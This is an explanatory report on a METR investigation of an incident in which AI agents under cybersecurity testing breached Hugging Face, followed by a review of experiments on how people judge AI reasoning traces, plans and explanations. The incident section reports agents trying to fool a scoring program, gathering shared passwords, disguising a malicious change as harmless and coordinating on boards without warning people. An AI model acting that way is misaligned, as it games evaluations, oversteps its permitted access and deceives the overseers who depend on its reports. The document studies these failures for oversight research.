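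Other errors came from the agents that did the analysis. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to follow and often failed to highlight the main findings. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It summarized one incident without making clear that the agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one.

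About 5% of the agents in the incident were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was another reason for caution. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. METR rates the model's judgement well below a human researcher's, but also says that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without such help. Both statements are convincing, so the broad findings, which rest on many transcripts, deserve more trust than the individual anecdotes.

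### What METR concluded about motive

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal answers. METR instead concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't be exploited. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. The investigators needed information about the test itself to learn that the check was off,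 because every agent in the transcripts believed it was on.

To examine motives, METR had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
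| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it picked the scoring program for about 60% of them and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. This supports METR's conclusion only weakly. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and the motives can overlap, since an agent might want other agents' transcripts in order to learn about scoring. The labels also assume that the agents' written reasoning reflects what drove them, and the research on faithfulness shows that it may not. Agents also spent days experimenting with the scoring program, some while neglecting their own tasks. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on their stated reasons.

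The evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules is more direct. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, they often wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few held back for ethical reasons. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered warning a person, and none that did.

No single step in this record fits the definition of a decisive error. One agent set up the main board on 8 July, and the next morning it suggested looking for a way into a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. The attack escalated two days later. But other agents had started a different board five hours before the main one, and hundreds were looking for the same information. If somebody had corrected the agent that set up the main board, another would probably have done much the same. When an event has this many possible starting points, it makes more sense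 to look for conditions that all the agents shared, such as impossible tasks and a channel that OpenAI had failed to close.

### What METR could not establish

METR could not run new experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not change one detail and see whether the agents would do it again. They don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether the agents would have reached their goal if they had continued.

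The agreed questions also excluded such topics as how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR also admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its findings.

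### How OpenAI's own account compares

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, 26 August, also identifies an internal research model as the main driver. METR did not see OpenAI's account beforehand, but METR's work had informed it, so their agreement is only partly independent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the agents were trying to complete their cybersecurity tests, which is compatible with METR's more specific finding about the scoring program.

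The accounts differ most in how far back they go. METR focused on one week in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the activities leading up to the breach began in May. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued aims their developers had not intended) as of security. METR's earliest transcript, from 26 June, already shows an agent finding a message board that other agents had set up, so METR's records start after the activity began.

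With the longer view, OpenAI also found a possible cause that METR had agreed not to examine. Axios reports that OpenAI found evidence its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that guardrails the company uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not test this, but thought the filters OpenAI had switched off for the cybersecurity tests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The claims about safeguards and the claims about training both depend on records that only OpenAI has examined. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to carry out such investigations or at least review them.

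## What experiments show about visibility and justified trust

In the invented checkout run, the shop needs an investigator only because the engineer accepted a wrong report. Traces, evidence graphs and interim reports are meant to help people reject such reports. Researchers test this by giving people different displays, making some of the outputs wrong and recording which ones people accept.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

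*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, which studies of AI often mix up. Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An engineer may distrust the agent but still add the index because the shop is losing customers. Another may trust the agent and accept every report, including the wrong ones.

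The distinction comes from research on older kinds of automation. Lee and See argued in 2004 that trust develops from beliefs into attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that these four don't always match, so a trust rating doesn't reliably predict what a person will do. The experiments with the talking car assistant and the spreadsheet tool PISTA found that trust increased, but neither showed that people became better at rejecting wrong results.

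Two measures describe how often people accept mistakes:

```
false acceptance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs
false trust      = wrong outputs accepted / all outputs accepted
```

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right reports and 50% of wrong ones. This invented table shows 1,000 reports from an agent before and after an improvement:

| | Before: 200 wrong reports | After: 50 wrong reports |
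|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted | 720 of 800 | 855 of 950 |
| Wrong reports accepted | 100 of 200 | 25 of 50 |
| False acceptance | 50% | 50% |
| False trust | 12.2% | 2.8% |

False trust fell because the agent made fewer mistakes, but the reviewer is no better at catching them. False trust also falls when people accept more right reports, even if they catch no more wrong ones. False acceptance is flawed too, because a reviewer who rejects everything gets the best possible score, zero. An experiment therefore needs to report both how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

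### Reasoning traces and answers people cannot check

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight problems, four with a right answer and four with a wrong one, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

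The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw either the raw reasoning trace from the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace by a second model, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A model wrote the arguments after the answer had been generated.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
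|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Because half the answers were wrong, false trust can be calculated from the two acceptance rates. It is 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%, for the answer alone, and 54.0 / (75.0 + 54.0), or 41.9%, for the reasoning trace.

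According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The tables only partly support this for traces, since people who saw them accepted many more right answers but about the same share of wrong ones. According to the introduction, traces also significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in the table false trust is lower with traces. The abstract's description fits one-sided arguments better, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

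Palod and colleagues compare every display with the two-sided arguments in their significance tests, so they never test traces against the answer alone. A rough calculation for that comparison, treating each judgement as independent, suggests that traces raised acceptance of right answers by between 2 and 28 percentage points. The change in acceptance of wrong answers could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made several judgements. Traces may therefore have done some of the harm that the abstract describes, but this experiment doesn't show it.

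The evidence better supports a narrower warning that people who feel they have understood an AI's reasoning may still misjudge its answer. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing traces may have accompanied more wrong answers, in which case confusion was a useful signal. Participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful, although it was written after the answer and so played no part in producing it.

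The study covers people who can't check an answer, so it is a poor match for an engineer with access to the logs. Even so, among people who said they could not solve a problem, false trust was lowest when they saw traces (43.9%) and highest when they saw only the answer (54.3%). Yet one would expect a plausible but wrong trace to mislead this group most.

### Arguments on both sides

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group, but more right ones than people who saw only the answer. In the main statistical analysis, their judgements were also significantly more accurate than those of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). However, the paper makes 15 such comparisons, and a simpler calculation gives a range of −2.6 to 17.0 percentage points for the gain in accuracy. Separate tests for right and wrong answers found no significant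 difference between these two groups. The clearest difference was from people who saw a one-sided argument, whose odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high (p = 0.017).

Two-sided arguments and traces led to almost exactly the same accuracy, so the choice between them depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose people behave as they did in the experiment, but only 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong. With traces, they would accept 675 right reports and 54 wrong ones. With two-sided arguments, they would accept about 609 right reports and 47 wrong ones. Two-sided arguments would therefore lead them to reject seven more wrong reports, but also 66 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong report does more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might not be true if the wrong report leads to an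 unnecessary index on a live database, but it probably would be if it leads to an irreversible deletion.

The quality of the opposing argument also matters. In the example Palod and colleagues print, the AI's answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Such objections apply to almost any calculation, so they give the reader little reason to doubt one answer more than another. In the invented run, the objection that eleven checkouts were slow on Wednesday, before the release, is far more useful to the engineer because it conflicts with the agent's specific explanation.

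### When the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't

The engineer also knows that the shop is quiet between three and four in the afternoon. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how showing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of such private knowledge. They had 752 people play hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined the right decision.

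For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had only the ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned money for every correct one. While waiting for the recommendation, one group saw only the words "AI is thinking". Another saw one line of reasoning behind it, and a third saw three.

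| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when the person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People sensibly agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did. But those who saw its reasoning adjusted less, and their extra information improved their accuracy less (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and p = 0.002 for extensive reasoning). Brief reasoning raised agreement about as much as extensive reasoning, so a short summary would probably not avoid the problem.

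The effect is real but modest. A loss of 3.2 points over 20 candidates amounts to about two-thirds of one decision. Part of it may also come from higher starting accuracy, which leaves less to gain. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy while people and the AI had the same information. The smaller gain therefore doesn't measure how much worse the final decisions were. Agreement rates don't measure false acceptance either, because they combine agreement with good and bad recommendations.

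Still, the design rules out some explanations. Participants had already committed to a decision, so they couldn't adopt the AI's view as their first impression. The researchers had also told them about the information the AI was missing, so they hadn't overlooked it. Similarly, the engineer might read a persuasive account of the database query and give too little weight to what they know about quiet hours. Chen and colleagues suggest studying systems that ask users what they know before settling on a recommendation.

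### Which flaws readers notice

Reviewers must notice a flaw before they can act on it. Park and colleagues showed 800 people one case each, consisting of a picture, a description of a social situation, and a model's moral verdict with its reasoning. They left the reasoning intact in some cases and damaged it in others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their willingness to trust the system with similar judgements.

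| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% figure for intact reasoning is the false-alarm rate. Six in ten people failed to notice a missing step, even though the question told them to look for an error. People who receive a report in the morning get no such prompt. Those who missed an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact reasoning, while those who noticed an error gave 1.99.

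This doesn't prove that missing an error causes trust. Someone who dislikes the verdict may read the reasoning more critically, and people often start with strong opinions about moral cases. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. But it makes sense that omissions would be harder to spot than contradictions in any field, because an omission leaves nothing in the text for the reader to point at. The flaw in "Payment provider ruled out" is an omission. Everything the agent wrote about the payment logs was true, but it left out the hours that mattered.

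Language models have the same weakness. Six models given the task found 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the missing steps. When asked specifically about omissions, one judging model found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the intact explanations. A company that uses a second model to look for gaps in an agent's evidence should therefore expect many false alarms.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, adding words such as "definitely" or "without doubt" to some explanations and "might" or "perhaps" to others. People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Trust and agreement barely changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone discourages scrutiny without making people feel more trusting. If so, a trust questionnaire would not reveal the problem.

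The evidence on tone is weaker than it looks, because the averages for tone appear to include the intact explanations, since detection averaged about 58% across the three types of flawed reasoning, well above any of the figures for tone. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports of errors, although the effect was strongest for missing steps. The finding is a reason for a long-running agent to report "no delays in one hour of logs" rather than "clearly not the payment provider", though the first wording would be better even without this evidence.

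Visible flaws can also protect people from wrong answers. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and other researchers, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which people answered general knowledge questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanations contained inconsistencies. Readers can use a source to check an answer, and have reason to check when they notice an inconsistency. A developer who polishes an agent's report until no inconsistency shows may therefore remove one of the few warnings that readers notice.

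### Plans that look right

The experiments on reasoning had people judge finished answers or recommendations. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) instead studied 248 people working with an agent that planned a task and then carried it out with tools. The six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, were simulated and involved no real money.

The researchers compared four groups. The first could edit the agent's plan before work began, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. While the agent worked, the second group saw each action before it happened and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with one of their own. They could also have the agent repeat a step if they disliked the result. The third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome,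 and later whether they trusted the process that had carried it out.

Three of the agent's plans were good and three had flaws. The table shows, for each task, the range of trust across the two groups that could not edit plans. The last column gives the results for the group that could not intervene at all.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
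| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Alarms | Good | 94–97% | 95% |
| Flights | Good | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted flawed and good plans equally often, 87% of the time, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was good. He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans looked, with numbered steps that covered most of what the task required. The currency plan put both exchanges in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. Participants had learned about the one-action limit in a tutorial, but most trusted the plan anyway.

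The table also shows a problem with how the study defines justified trust. The study counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although that plan usually worked, and trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the agent nearly always failed. The currency task is the most convincing evidence of misplaced trust, because its plan was flawed and never worked. The Japan task shows the limits of reviewing plans. The mistake came later, when the agent chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so even a perfect reviewer could not have predicted it from the plan.

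Letting people take part did not make their trust more accurate. Whether they edited plans, supervised actions or did both, they judged the agent's final results correctly about 65% of the time, the same as people who did neither. Taking part did improve some results and worsen others. Editing plans raised the share of correct currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already good, editing lowered correct outcomes from 89–95% to 75–82%. Supervising the agent's actions raised correct outcomes for the Japan trip from 6% to 23%. People who took part also found the work more demanding and felt less confident, though lower confidence may be reasonable when a task is going wrong.

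The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than those that now run overnight, and participants couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun. A current agent would make fewer obvious mistakes, and a better interface would let people correct the plan during execution. Neither change would necessarily help people tell a good plan from a flawed one, and as agents improve, the remaining flaws are likely to be harder to see in a numbered list.

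### Why the results differ

Older experiments, which used AI systems that classified or predicted, showed mixed results. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI, whether it was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing an AI's confidence brought people's trust closer to its actual accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, most of them from 2023 to 2025. They list seven in which a design change improved appropriate reliance, five in which it worsened it and six with no explicit effect.

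Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether a display gives people a way to check the output. A student who can't solve an exam problem has to judge a reasoning trace by how it sounds. The hiring managers knew a fact that the AI lacked, but they could not learn from its reasoning how to combine that fact with the recommendation. Sources give people something to check, and in Kim's experiment they reduced reliance on wrong answers. Palod and colleagues deliberately made checking difficult so that any effect would come from the explanation. We can therefore learn little from their results about a display whose main purpose is to let people check the work.

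Checking also has to be quick. The engineer in the checkout run could verify any claim by repeating the agent's work, but that might take all day. Opening a link to the payment query takes a minute. If the link leads to 400 pages of logs, the engineer, much like the student, has to judge the summary by how convincing it sounds.

A display that helps people catch mistakes in one task may do nothing for another, because the mistakes differ. In an exam problem, one wrong step can spoil the answer, so following the reasoning may reveal the mistake. A moral case may have no agreed answer, and people can reject good reasoning because they dislike the verdict. The currency plan failed because of a rule about how the agent worked, so a participant could understand banking and still miss the flaw. To spot the mistake in the checkout run, a person has to know when the shop is busy.

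The experiments also contain far more mistakes than most people see at work. Half of the exam answers were wrong, half of the plans had flaws, and three of the four versions of the moral reasoning contained an error. Researchers need many mistakes to measure false acceptance with a few hundred participants. In ordinary use, where most reports are right, false trust would be much less common, but people might also stop checking. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, testers missed more of them after many prompts, which suggests that people do check less over time. The false acceptance rates from short experiments may therefore be too low for an engineer who has received good reports every morning for a month.

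Participants' expertise could affect the results in either direction. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Chen and colleagues expect that experts might resist an AI's reasoning because they have more confidence in their own knowledge, or might find it more persuasive if it uses the language of their field. The invented agent's report would use that language, since it discusses query plans, indexes and response times.

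None of the four main experiments had professionals review hours of an agent's work. The exam study took about 20 minutes and the planning study 30 to 40, and no one had to read a record longer than a single reasoning trace or a short plan. People who judged the exam answers got about four in ten judgements wrong, even with everything relevant on one screen. A reviewer of an overnight run also has to decide which parts of the record to open.
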